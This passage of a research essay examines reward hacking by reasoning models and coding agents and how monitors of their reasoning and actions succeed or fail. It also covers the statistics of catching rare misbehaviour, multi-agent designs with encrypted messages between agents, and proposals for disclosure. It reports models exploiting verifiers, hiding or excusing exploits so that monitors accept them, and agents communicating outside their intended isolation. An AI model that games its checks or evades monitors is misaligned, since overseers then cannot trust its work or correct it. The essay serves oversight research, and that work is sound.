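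Reinforcement learning is itself a form of selection, which may explain this result. It draws many samples and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so a model can learn to use an exploit regularly without ever working it out in writing. A single chain from such a model can then show no more sign of intent to exploit the checker than a best-of-n sample that won by accident.

Yan and Hewitt partly repaired the problem by telling the models what the reward favoured. They had another language model write several descriptions of the reward based on a selection of scored outputs. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score, and used it to train models to mention the reward in their reasoning. The monitor then flagged 85% of the exploiting runs, but also wrongly flagged more runs from correctly trained models. According to one description, a high reward required "exceeding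 the 1,351-word limit", and a developer who read that could fix the reward itself.

Models may also write about an exploit without presenting it as one. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits had an explicit rationale, typically about saving time, and 28% had none. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports cases where the code contained an exploit but the reasoning either omitted it or presented it as legitimate.

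Such excuses can fool a monitor, particularly on large tasks. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on self-contained programming problems, but only 42–65% in larger software projects. In one project, Claude Opus 4.1 justified a change that contradicted its instructions as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

### Does a longer run cheat more?

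More reasoning slightly increases reward hacking on average, but the effect depends on the model and the task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured it in eight settings, such as customer service, sales and programming. All six models cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. More effort also reduced cheating by every model in at least one setting. In the sales setting, for example, where a model could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales, extra reasoning made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more.

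The two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other setting. More reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it can also lead the model to reconsider one it would otherwise have used.

Training affected how often models cheated more than reasoning effort did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later model cheated 32–170% more often. An overseer is therefore unlikely to undo the effect of training by cutting a model's reasoning budget.

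Extra turns also seem to increase cheating modestly. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit their work after seeing which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. On the original, solvable versions of the tasks, the success rate rose from 80% to 83%.

Thaman linked up to seven tasks, so that each needed the results of the last. Exploits were rare in runs of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. A longer run also gives the agent more opportunities to cheat, but that alone would produce a steady rise. Each model did only five runs at each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

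*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared serial and branching searches. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. With Claude Code, the gap was 43–48 points whether the agent refined one program or explored several branches. The search method mattered more with the other two agents, but the best method was different for each.

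This gap probably overstates deliberate cheating. A program that handles each feature but fails on combinations may just be unfinished, which would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps. But some cases are unambiguous, such as one agent's "compiler" that was actually a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

Findings are also mixed on whether harder tasks lead to more cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that cheating mostly increased as games such as Wordle became harder, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier programming tasks. The likely reason is that no task in the programming study had an honest solution, and more complex projects also made it harder to work out how to cheat. When Thaman made honest solutions harder but left the exploits unchanged, all 13 models cheated more, with o3's rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6%. The amount of cheating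 seems to depend on how much easier it is than doing the work.

### Repairing the verifier

Closing off exploits works well against deliberate cheating. Thaman restricted which files agents could read, protected the evaluation code and checked intermediate steps. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task completion rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one task, o3 had found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman blocked access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

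Agents may still try to cheat when the verifier is well defended. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents large software projects that used an average of 27.2 million tokens per run, including text the agents reread. Before accepting a task, the researchers had another agent search for ways to cheat on it and fixed what it found. They also combined several kinds of check to block shortcuts. They still found attempts at reward hacking in 13.8% of 1,300 runs.

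Other repairs have drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but stopped only the models that cheated by editing them. Letting the agent stop and report that a task was impossible reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

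Telling a model not to cheat is less dependable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents, which often submitted exploits they recognized as invalid. Prompts that stressed valid solutions reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Reading a model's reasoning is most useful for catching exploits that the model has to discover during the run, because it often writes down what it has noticed about the verifier and how it plans to use that. Developers can also use those notes to work out what to fix, as they did at OpenAI. However, Baker and colleagues warn that if developers fix only the flaws that a monitor finds in the reasoning, training could gradually favour the exploits that the monitor misses, though they had seen no evidence of this.

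Repairing the verifier matters most for accidental exploits that best-of-n selects, and for simple or habitual ones that a model uses without mentioning them. To find these exploits, a developer has to apply a stricter test to answers the verifier accepted and see which ones fail.

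## What does it take to catch rare misbehaviour in one chain or in many?

An overseer who draws more samples is more likely to see a rare behaviour at least once, but also gets more false alarms. One long chain produces fewer alarms, but monitors tend to miss more as the text gets longer. The best approach depends on whether the overseer wants to stop bad answers from going out or to learn how often the model misbehaves.

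### Appearing, winning and doing damage

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability q in each independent sample. The chance that all n samples are harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one bad sample = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the probability q of the behaviour appearing in any one sample is 0.001, a test of 100 samples has about a 9.5% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs about 3/q samples, which here is 3,000.

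A behaviour that appears in a sample may never reach the user. With the same q and 16 samples for each of 100,000 requests, about 1,588 requests get at least one bad chain. If the selection is unrelated to the misbehaviour, the system returns about 100 bad answers, the same as with one sample per request. If the verifier always gives the bad chain the top score, the system returns all 1,588. A majority vote returns almost none, as long as the bad answers differ from the usual ones and the model misbehaves equally rarely on every request.

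A bad answer does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm before the system selects an answer. If 16 agents can all send emails or change shared files while they work, one can do damage even if the system later rejects its answer. Parallel sampling therefore protects the user only if the samples can't affect anything until the system has chosen one. With one long chain, there are no alternatives to choose from, so selection can't filter out any misbehaviour.

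### Many requests or many samples of one request?

An average rate of 0.1% can mean that every request carries a small risk, or that a few requests carry a large one. This changes how a tester should spend 100 samples:

| Chance of seeing the behaviour | Every request has a 0.1% risk | One request in 100 has a 10% risk, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples of one request | 9.5% | 1% |
| One sample of each of 100 requests | 9.5% | 9.5% |

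When the risk is concentrated in a few requests, sampling one request repeatedly is a poor way to find out whether a problem exists, because the tester has probably picked a safe request. But once the tester has found a risky request, repeated samples can measure how often it produces the behaviour. If the rate is 10%, a hundred samples would show the behaviour about ten times, whereas a single bad sample could be a fluke. In ordinary use, parallel sampling provides evidence about this rate, since it draws several samples for each request that users happen to make.

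### Forecasting the worst request

A developer might test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict which behaviours would appear across the larger number. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. These probabilities can be informative even when the test produces no failures, because a request with a one-in-10,000 chance is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

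If each of n requests gets one response, the overall risk is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first request's elicitation probability, and so on. The total can be high even if each request's probability is low. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To forecast the highest elicitation probability among many requests, the researchers extend a pattern in the highest ones from the test. If we write a probability as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the worst request's k by a roughly constant factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows below. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 divides k by 1.5, so the forecast keeps dividing by 1.5:

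| Number of requests | k for the worst request | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They take the shape of the curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.

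They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence.

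Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This measurement takes a single forward pass but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request's probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that set Claude up as different kinds of assistant, then gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

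The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones. Attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it would break that assumption.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on the single attempt, but a lower rate of 63.9% with repeated sampling.

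Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a method called importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, sampled from that version, and then corrected for how much more often it gave harmful answers:

weight of a harmful answer = its probability from the ordinary model / its probability from the unsafe version

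Suppose the ordinary model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives it once in five. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives it about 100 times. Each of those is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimated rate for the ordinary model is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. If the tester drew the 500 samples from the ordinary model instead, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

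This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also used it to measure how much the wording of a request matters, by having another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Sampling one wording repeatedly can therefore tell us very little about how a model will respond to another.

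The two approaches work well together. The method of Jones and colleagues needs an elicitation probability for each test request, which importance sampling can estimate without relying on a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the highest risks among 70% of their reworded requests using estimates from the other 30%.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals and a judge that recognizes harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't write out reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models, but long chains would probably make the estimates noisier. The weight is a product of one ratio per token, so if the two versions' probabilities differed by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 4,000-token response would differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Using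 the unsafe version only for the first part of the response, as the researchers do in one refinement, could help.

### False alarms add up too

The formula for rare behaviour also applies to a monitor's mistakes. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chains, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 15% chance of flagging at least one of 16 harmless chains and about a 47% chance with 64. To keep that chance at 1% for 64 chains, the false-alarm rate for each chain would have to be about 0.016%. A monitor set to flag so few harmless chains would probably also miss more misbehaviour.

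The mistakes may not be independent. Chains that answer the same prompt tend to cover the same subject, so a monitor that tends to flag computer security might flag most of the chains for one request and none for another. That would concentrate the false alarms in fewer batches, but the average would still be 0.64 per 64 harmless chains.

Most alarms about a rare behaviour will be false. Suppose the model misbehaves in 0.1% of chains, and the monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Over 100,000 requests with one chain each, the monitor raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones, so 7% of the alarms are true. With 16 chains per request, that share is the same, but there are 16 times as many alarms.

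Software can simply redo each flagged chain, but people who review thousands of harmless ones may stop paying close attention.

### Every chain, the winner or a random few?

The following table uses the same monitor, with 100,000 requests and 16 chains of 4,000 tokens for each. Of these chains, 1,600 are bad, and 100 of those are selected, assuming that selection is unrelated to misbehaviour. An answer counts as stopped if the monitor flags its chain before the user receives the answer.

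| What the monitor reads | Tokens read per request | Bad chains flagged | Bad answers stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 chains | 64,000 | 1,280 | 80 | 15,984 |
| Only the winner | 4,000 | 80 | 80 | 999 |
| Four at random | 16,000 | 320 | 20 | 3,996 |
| The winner and three others at random | 16,000 | 320 | 80 | 3,996 |

If the only aim is to stop bad answers, the monitor can read just the winning chain. Reading all 16 chains takes 16 times as many tokens and stops no more bad answers. Reading the winner stops more bad answers if the verifier favours misbehaviour. In the worst case, where a bad chain wins whenever there is one among the 16, the monitor would stop about 1,270 of the 1,588 bad answers, provided it recognizes them as often as before.

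The losing chains matter if the model could have acted in them before the verifier chose a winner, or if the overseer wants to know how the model usually behaves. A losing chain might also reveal a gap in the tests that the winner exploited by accident. Reading the winner and three random losers takes as much work as reading four random chains and stops four times as many bad answers. But the overseer should leave the winner out when estimating how often the model misbehaves, because the verifier chose it.

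These options also cause different delays. A monitor can read finished text much faster than a model can write it, because it doesn't have to produce the tokens one at a time. It can check all 16 chains in parallel as they finish, but to read only the winner, it has to wait for the selection. Random checks can happen after the user has the answer, which adds no delay but can't prevent harm from that answer. UK AISI describes monitors as a way to stop an agent before it can cause harm. For an agent that acts as it goes, this means checking each risky step before the agent takes it.

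### Do monitors miss more in long texts?

Monitors generally do worse on longer texts, though some drop much more than others. In experiments by Ghorbanpour and Fraser from October 2025, summarized by the Munich research centre MCML, three families of open models looked for toxic or hateful sentences in texts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models found a smaller share of the harmful content as the texts got longer. They did better when harmful sentences were near the beginning and worse when they were very sparse. A 20-token sentence makes up 0.5% of a 4,000-token chain but only 0.03% of a 64,000-token one.

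Frontier models that monitor coding agents also miss dangerous actions more often in transcripts of hundreds of thousands of tokens than in short ones, especially when the action is in the middle. Checking the transcript at several points as it grows helps, because the monitor then sees each action soon after it happens.

Results on short texts don't show which monitors will have this problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When given a transcript from a paired condition to compare and a rule to apply, two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. When given only one transcript, the monitors were right about half the time at every length, because the researchers designed the test so that a single transcript contained no clue. Some misbehaviour can only be detected by comparing transcripts.

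A flag on a long chain also takes more work to check. Tests like *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measure whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour in a record, but not whether it can locate it. A correct yes-or-no verdict on a 48,000-word chain leaves a reviewer with all 48,000 words to search, compared with 3,000 if the verdict is on one of 16 shorter chains.

### Can a monitor stop reading early?

*HarmThoughts* (2026) reports that safety failures often emerge gradually, in which case monitoring only the start of a chain would save work but could miss them. A model that someone is trying to trick into giving harmful help may first consider refusing, then find reasons to comply, and only later break the task into steps. A remark that the activity is illegal could come before either a refusal or detailed instructions.

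The model's activations can reveal more than its text at this stage. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to small open reasoning models and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final answer would be safe. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's activations and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the probe finds most of the safe answers and is usually right when it predicts one.

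The probe's score rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the chain, and the probe needed roughly half the chain to be reliable. Its accuracy stayed about the same on longer chains, while classifiers that read the text got slightly worse. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students after training on only 100 examples. Students who studied those examples did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length. One student said that studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

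These models had received no further safety training after learning to reason, and the study covered only refusals of harmful requests. Customers of closed models can't use such a probe because they can't see the activations.

Early signs were far less useful for predicting whether coding agents would succeed. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 agent runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. A monitor that had seen the first 20,000 tokens ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task 50% of the time, the same as guessing. By that point in the largest dataset, 88% of the agents had run tests and 33% had edited code.

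The monitors did better when they compared attempts at different tasks, because they could recognize which tasks were hard. The study was about failure rather than misbehaviour, but the result matters for parallel sampling because all 16 chains for a request have the same task. A monitor that has learned to recognize risky tasks could score well on a benchmark and still fail to identify the bad chain among the 16. A fair test would compare good and bad chains for the same prompt.

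Stopping a long run also throws away work. If the limit is 75,000 tokens, an agent that restarts after 20,000 has 55,000 left. Srinivasan and colleagues found that in 216 of the 224 configurations they tested, letting runs continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting them. Discarding one of 16 short chains wastes only 4,000 tokens, so an overseer who expects many false alarms may prefer short chains.

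### What monitoring costs

Monitoring costs more when the monitor makes more separate checks. Suppose the monitor is the same model that wrote the chains, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, and the monitor writes 1,000 tokens of its own reasoning for each check. For a budget of 64,000 tokens, the costs would be:

| Monitoring method | Reading, in written-token equivalents | Writing | Total, compared with generation |
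|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of 16 chains, one check | 800 | 1,000 | 3% |
| One long chain, one check at the end | 12,800 | 1,000 | 22% |
| All 16 chains, one check each | 12,800 | 16,000 | 45% |
| One long chain, checked every 4,000 tokens from the start | 108,800 | 16,000 | 195% |

The last method is expensive because the monitor rereads the earlier parts of the chain at every check, reading 544,000 tokens in all. If the software can store the monitor's calculations for text it has already read, the cost falls to about 45%, the same as for the 16 short chains.

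A cheaper monitor can reduce all these costs. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four models at detecting nine types of failure in 100 records of AI systems answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched human labels 96.2% of the time and cost $0.17, while GPT-5.4 matched them 96.4% of the time for $4.89. The small difference in accuracy may be misleading, because a model can match most of the labels just by marking rare failures as absent. The failures were also ordinary ones, and deliberate misbehaviour could require a stronger monitor.

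### What extra samples can tell an overseer

When samples disagree, the ordinary ones can help an overseer judge the odd one. If 15 chains fix a bug and one edits the test instead, the 15 show that an honest solution was available, which makes the edit harder to excuse. Agreement is less informative, because a misleading prompt can affect all 16 chains. The overseer has to change the prompt and compare the results to find such a cause.

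The share of samples that misbehave gives a rough estimate of how often the model misbehaves on that prompt. If 3 of 16 samples misbehave, the true rate is probably between 4% and 46%. If none do, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 17%. Sixteen samples are therefore enough to distinguish a common behaviour from an occasional one, but not to rule out a rare one.

To catch the worst case, a monitor can score each chain for suspicion and send the highest-scoring one to a person, who then reads only about 3,000 words per request. This is the reverse of best-of-n, which selects the best sample. Across many requests, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer the developer can run the model at low risk.

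Replacing every flagged sample with a new one is less useful because it selects for misbehaviour that the monitor misses, as OpenAI's filter for cheating did.

A single long chain can also provide extra samples. Chan and colleagues built their dataset by cutting each chain after every sentence and having the model answer from that point. An overseer could use the same method on a suspicious chain to find where the answer changed from safe to unsafe. Each cut requires only a new answer, which takes much less compute than another 64,000-token chain.

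## How do current systems combine the two, and what do they show?

Comparing several reasoning chains is useful to models as well as overseers, and many current systems do it automatically. They run chains in parallel, then use another chain to read them and write the answer. This can be more accurate than choosing the most common answer, but it spreads the explanation over several texts, and customers often can't read all of them.

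### Three hybrid designs

In the simplest hybrid, several chains work on the same problem independently, and then a merging chain compares them and gives a final answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "heavy thinking" in *HEAVYSKILL*.

In a tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer picks the most promising, and the model continues from there. In a team of agents, a main agent divides a task into parts and gives them to subagents, which may create subagents of their own.

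| Design | Text it leaves | What the answer alone doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel chains with a merge | The original chains and the merging chain | Which chains the merge relied on, and why |
| Search tree | The chosen path, the abandoned branches and the scores | What the scorer rejected at each step |
| Team of agents | One record per agent, plus messages and shared files | Which agent introduced an idea, and who passed it on |

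A search tree gives a flawed scorer more influence than best-of-n does for the same amount of generated text. Suppose an exploit takes five unusual steps, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of proposing each step after taking the previous ones. A single chain completes the exploit once in 100,000 attempts. Best-of-4 writes 20 steps and raises this to at most one in 25,000. A search tree with four options at each of the five steps also writes 20 steps, but if the scorer always ranks the exploit's step highest, the chance of completing the exploit is (1 − 0.9⁴)⁵, or about one in 200. Someone who reads only the chosen path sees five steps that follow from each other, with no sign that the scorer rejected 15 alternatives.

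### HeavySkill: a merge in place of a vote

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Meituan, tested the two-stage design in May 2026 on models that were mostly from 2025. They ran 8 or 16 chains for each problem. Software then shortened the chains, because the full text could exceed the model's length limit, and shuffled them so that their order wouldn't bias the result. The merging chain's instructions were to look for errors instead of simply following the majority, and to rethink the problem if every chain seemed wrong. The researchers drew four merged answers for each problem and averaged their accuracy:

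| Model and mathematics test | Chains | Average single chain | Majority vote | Merged answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BeyondAIME | 8 | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5, BeyondAIME | 16 | 70.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 8 | 78.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 16 | 76.1% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K2, HMMT | 8 | 87.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 100% |
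| Kimi K2, HMMT | 16 | 88.5% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 100% |

GPT-5 gained a lot from merging, probably because a merge can recover a correct answer that only a few chains reached. In a separate test, a small model attempted 10,000 problems 16 times each. Among the problems where fewer than half of the chains were right, merging fixed more than 500 and left about 1,400 unsolved. Where more than half were right, merging made the results worse on only about 30 problems.

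Merging isn't always better. Voting did better than merging for GPT-OSS-20B, and Kimi K2's merged answers got slightly worse with more chains, though HMMT has only 30 problems. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, merging changed the five tested models' accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.5 points compared with an average single chain. Merging also takes more compute than voting because it needs another chain.

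The rule for choosing which chains to merge also matters. Wang and colleagues generated 256 chains per problem with another small model and compared four rules:

- **Most common answer:** keeping chains that reached the most frequent answer worked best by a clear margin.
- **Random:** this was the baseline.
- **Most diverse:** choosing chains that differed as much as possible did about as well as choosing at random.
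- **Longest:** this worked worst.

The most accurate rule has a drawback for overseers: it removes the dissenting chains, and any warnings in them, before they reach the merging chain.

When a dissenting answer reaches the merging chain, the chain's text can include a reason for rejecting that answer, whereas a majority vote records none. The stated reason may not be the real one, though, and it can only address what remained after the software shortened the original chains. An overseer therefore needs both the original chains and the shortened versions that the merging chain received.

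Sometimes the merging chain reaches a correct answer that none of the original chains did, so an overseer can't explain the answer by reading the originals alone. Wang and colleagues write that the chance of at least one correct merged answer exceeded the original chains' coverage in nearly half of their trials, but their tables show only three such cases. We can't tell from these totals how often merging produces a new correct answer on individual problems, because losses on some problems can offset gains on others.

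The researchers also fed merged answers back in for further rounds. Average accuracy rose, but the chance that at least one of the merged answers was right fell substantially. The answers probably became more alike, as they did when models revised their own work in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

HeavySkill also comes as a set of written instructions that a coding agent such as Claude Code can follow by itself. The instructions have the agent launch three to five subagents, compare their work and give the user only the final answer, without the comparison. Anyone who wants to check the comparison has to find it in the agent's records.

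### What OpenAI's customers can see

Wang and colleagues say that Google's Gemini, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, StepFun's PaCoRe and Meituan's own LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 use similar methods. OpenAI sells both merged reasoning and teams of agents, though its practice may not be typical of the other companies.

OpenAI described the Pro versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the ordinary models with a setting that uses parallel compute. It says only that the current pro mode, available with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, "aggregates the model work" behind the final answer. The company doesn't give the number of chains or explain how the system combines them. Customers can choose the reasoning effort separately, but can't use it to work out how many chains they are paying for.

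All the work is billed at the model's usual token price. At the prices in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, 16 chains of 4,000 tokens would cost $3.20. A merging chain that read all of them and wrote another 4,000 tokens would add $0.84.

The missing details matter for safety testing. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated safety results from the ordinary model as strong proxies for the Pro version and didn't rerun those evaluations with parallel compute. This is reasonable for estimating what each chain is likely to contain but less so for estimating what reaches the user, because selecting among chains can make a rare answer much more common, and merging them can produce an answer that none of them contained.

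OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for a test version of a feature for running teams of agents, describes a main agent that creates subagents, sends them messages and combines their results. By default, up to three subagents work at once, but there is no fixed limit on the total number or on how many levels of subagents they can create. OpenAI compares the feature to the "ultra" mode in Codex, its coding tool, and also offers teams of agents that use GPT-6 Astra.

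A customer using the feature through OpenAI's developer interface gets a partial record:

| Part of the record | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Agents' requests to use the customer's own software tools | Readable, with the agent's name |
| Text that subagents output | Readable |
| Which agent messaged which | Readable |
| What the messages say, including a subagent's first instructions | Encrypted |
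| Raw reasoning | Hidden |
| Summary of the reasoning | Unavailable in this mode |

A customer using a single agent can at least ask for a summary. When one agent in a team gives another a task, the customer can see that it did so and what the second agent produced, but not what the task was. If the second agent deletes the wrong files, the customer can't tell whether it misunderstood a good instruction or followed a bad one.

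Codex has a similar gap. It began encrypting the main agent's instructions to subagents in early June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. When the article appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra required encryption, while the smaller Luna left the instructions readable. Developers asked OpenAI to save a readable copy on the user's computer. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* that subagents' results remain readable, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it keeps readable copies of the instructions for business customers.

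By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company monitors full records, including chains of thought, whenever its staff use Astra with tools. The company has extended misalignment monitoring to all external use with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be able to review the action, but a task running through the developer interface stops without that option.

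Researchers outside the company sometimes get an edited version of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI published two of Astra's results about the gaps between prime numbers, it released the proofs with an "abridged chain of thought". Readers can check a proof without the full reasoning, but most of the work agents do has no such independent check.

Working in teams could also make Astra even harder to monitor. OpenAI attributes the model's lower monitorability partly to its greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks, though it still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. A team divides a complex task into simpler ones, so each subagent may need to write down less. OpenAI hasn't reported testing whether this makes teams harder to monitor than single agents, but such a test would be useful.

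### Agents that communicate are not independent samples

Agents in a team can influence each other even before they exchange messages. When OpenAI's main agent creates a subagent, it can pass on some or all of its own context. A mistake in that context then reaches every subagent that receives it. HeavySkill's parallel chains avoid this because each starts from the original problem and is instructed not to communicate with the others.

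When agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can spread to the rest. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 0.1% chance of noticing a flaw that lets a certain wrong answer pass a test. If they work alone, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1.6%, and a majority vote will nearly always reject that agent's answer. If the agent that finds the flaw tells the others and they all use it, the chance of a discovery is still 1.6%, but the wrong answer now wins unanimously, and the 16 matching answers look like strong evidence even though they all come from one discovery.

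Communication also changes what a monitor can learn from each record. The record of the agent that found the flaw may describe how it did so, while the other 15 may show only that the agents followed a suggestion. A monitor that reads one record at random will see the exploit but will probably miss its origin. To find the origin, it needs the messages in order and any shared files the agents used to pass information.

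Agents that are run separately may not stay separate. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other.

Readable messages can help an overseer, because agents that coordinate in text have to write down at least part of what they are coordinating. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) count this among the properties that make today's systems easier to oversee. They warn that future systems might store memories as vectors, which are much harder to interpret than text. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason without text will become dominant.

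OpenAI's encryption prevents customers from reading the messages sent to subagents, but the subagents receive ordinary text, which a monitor with access could read. If agents exchanged activation vectors instead, even the developer might not understand the messages.

### What developers could disclose

The AI safety research organization Redwood Research addresses the second problem in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Redwood wants developers to report regularly on whether their designs allow latent reasoning, or latent communication between copies of a model. The proposal covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the developer's staff use. Covering prototypes would give outsiders a warning before a company commits to a design that is hard to monitor.

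For reasoning, Redwood suggests reporting opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable steps. This measure is less useful for communication, because agents could exchange a lot of unreadable information with only a small increase in depth. They could do this by sharing parts of their KV caches, the stored calculations that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens. Redwood therefore also wants companies to say whether agents communicate in latents, store shared memories as latents, or receive parts of each other's caches.

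Outside experts would check the claims, but they might not need to see the design, because interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements could be enough. Developers would also share evidence about how well monitoring works, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. In one suggested test, testers give a model a legitimate task and a harmful side task, then measure whether it can complete the side task without a monitor catching it. They would start with a simple prompt, then train the model to evade the monitor.

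Under the third part of the proposal, each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. The policy would state which designs the company considers risky and what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable. Redwood also wants companies to reveal roughly how much of their research goes into these designs, for example as a share of computing power and staff.

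From these disclosures, outsiders would learn whether agents can communicate in a form nobody can read. A customer would still need separate rules about product records to find out how many chains pro mode runs, or what one agent told another about the customer's files.

The legal case for keeping such records is about accountability. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. The paper begins with incidents from 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted on outside systems without permission.

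LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. For a single agent, the obvious evidence is its reasoning and actions. For a hybrid system, an investigator could also need the rejected chains, the scores, the messages and the text that the merging chain read. A developer that kept only the final agent's record could comply with the reporting rule and still be unable to explain the incident.

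### Cost and trade secrets

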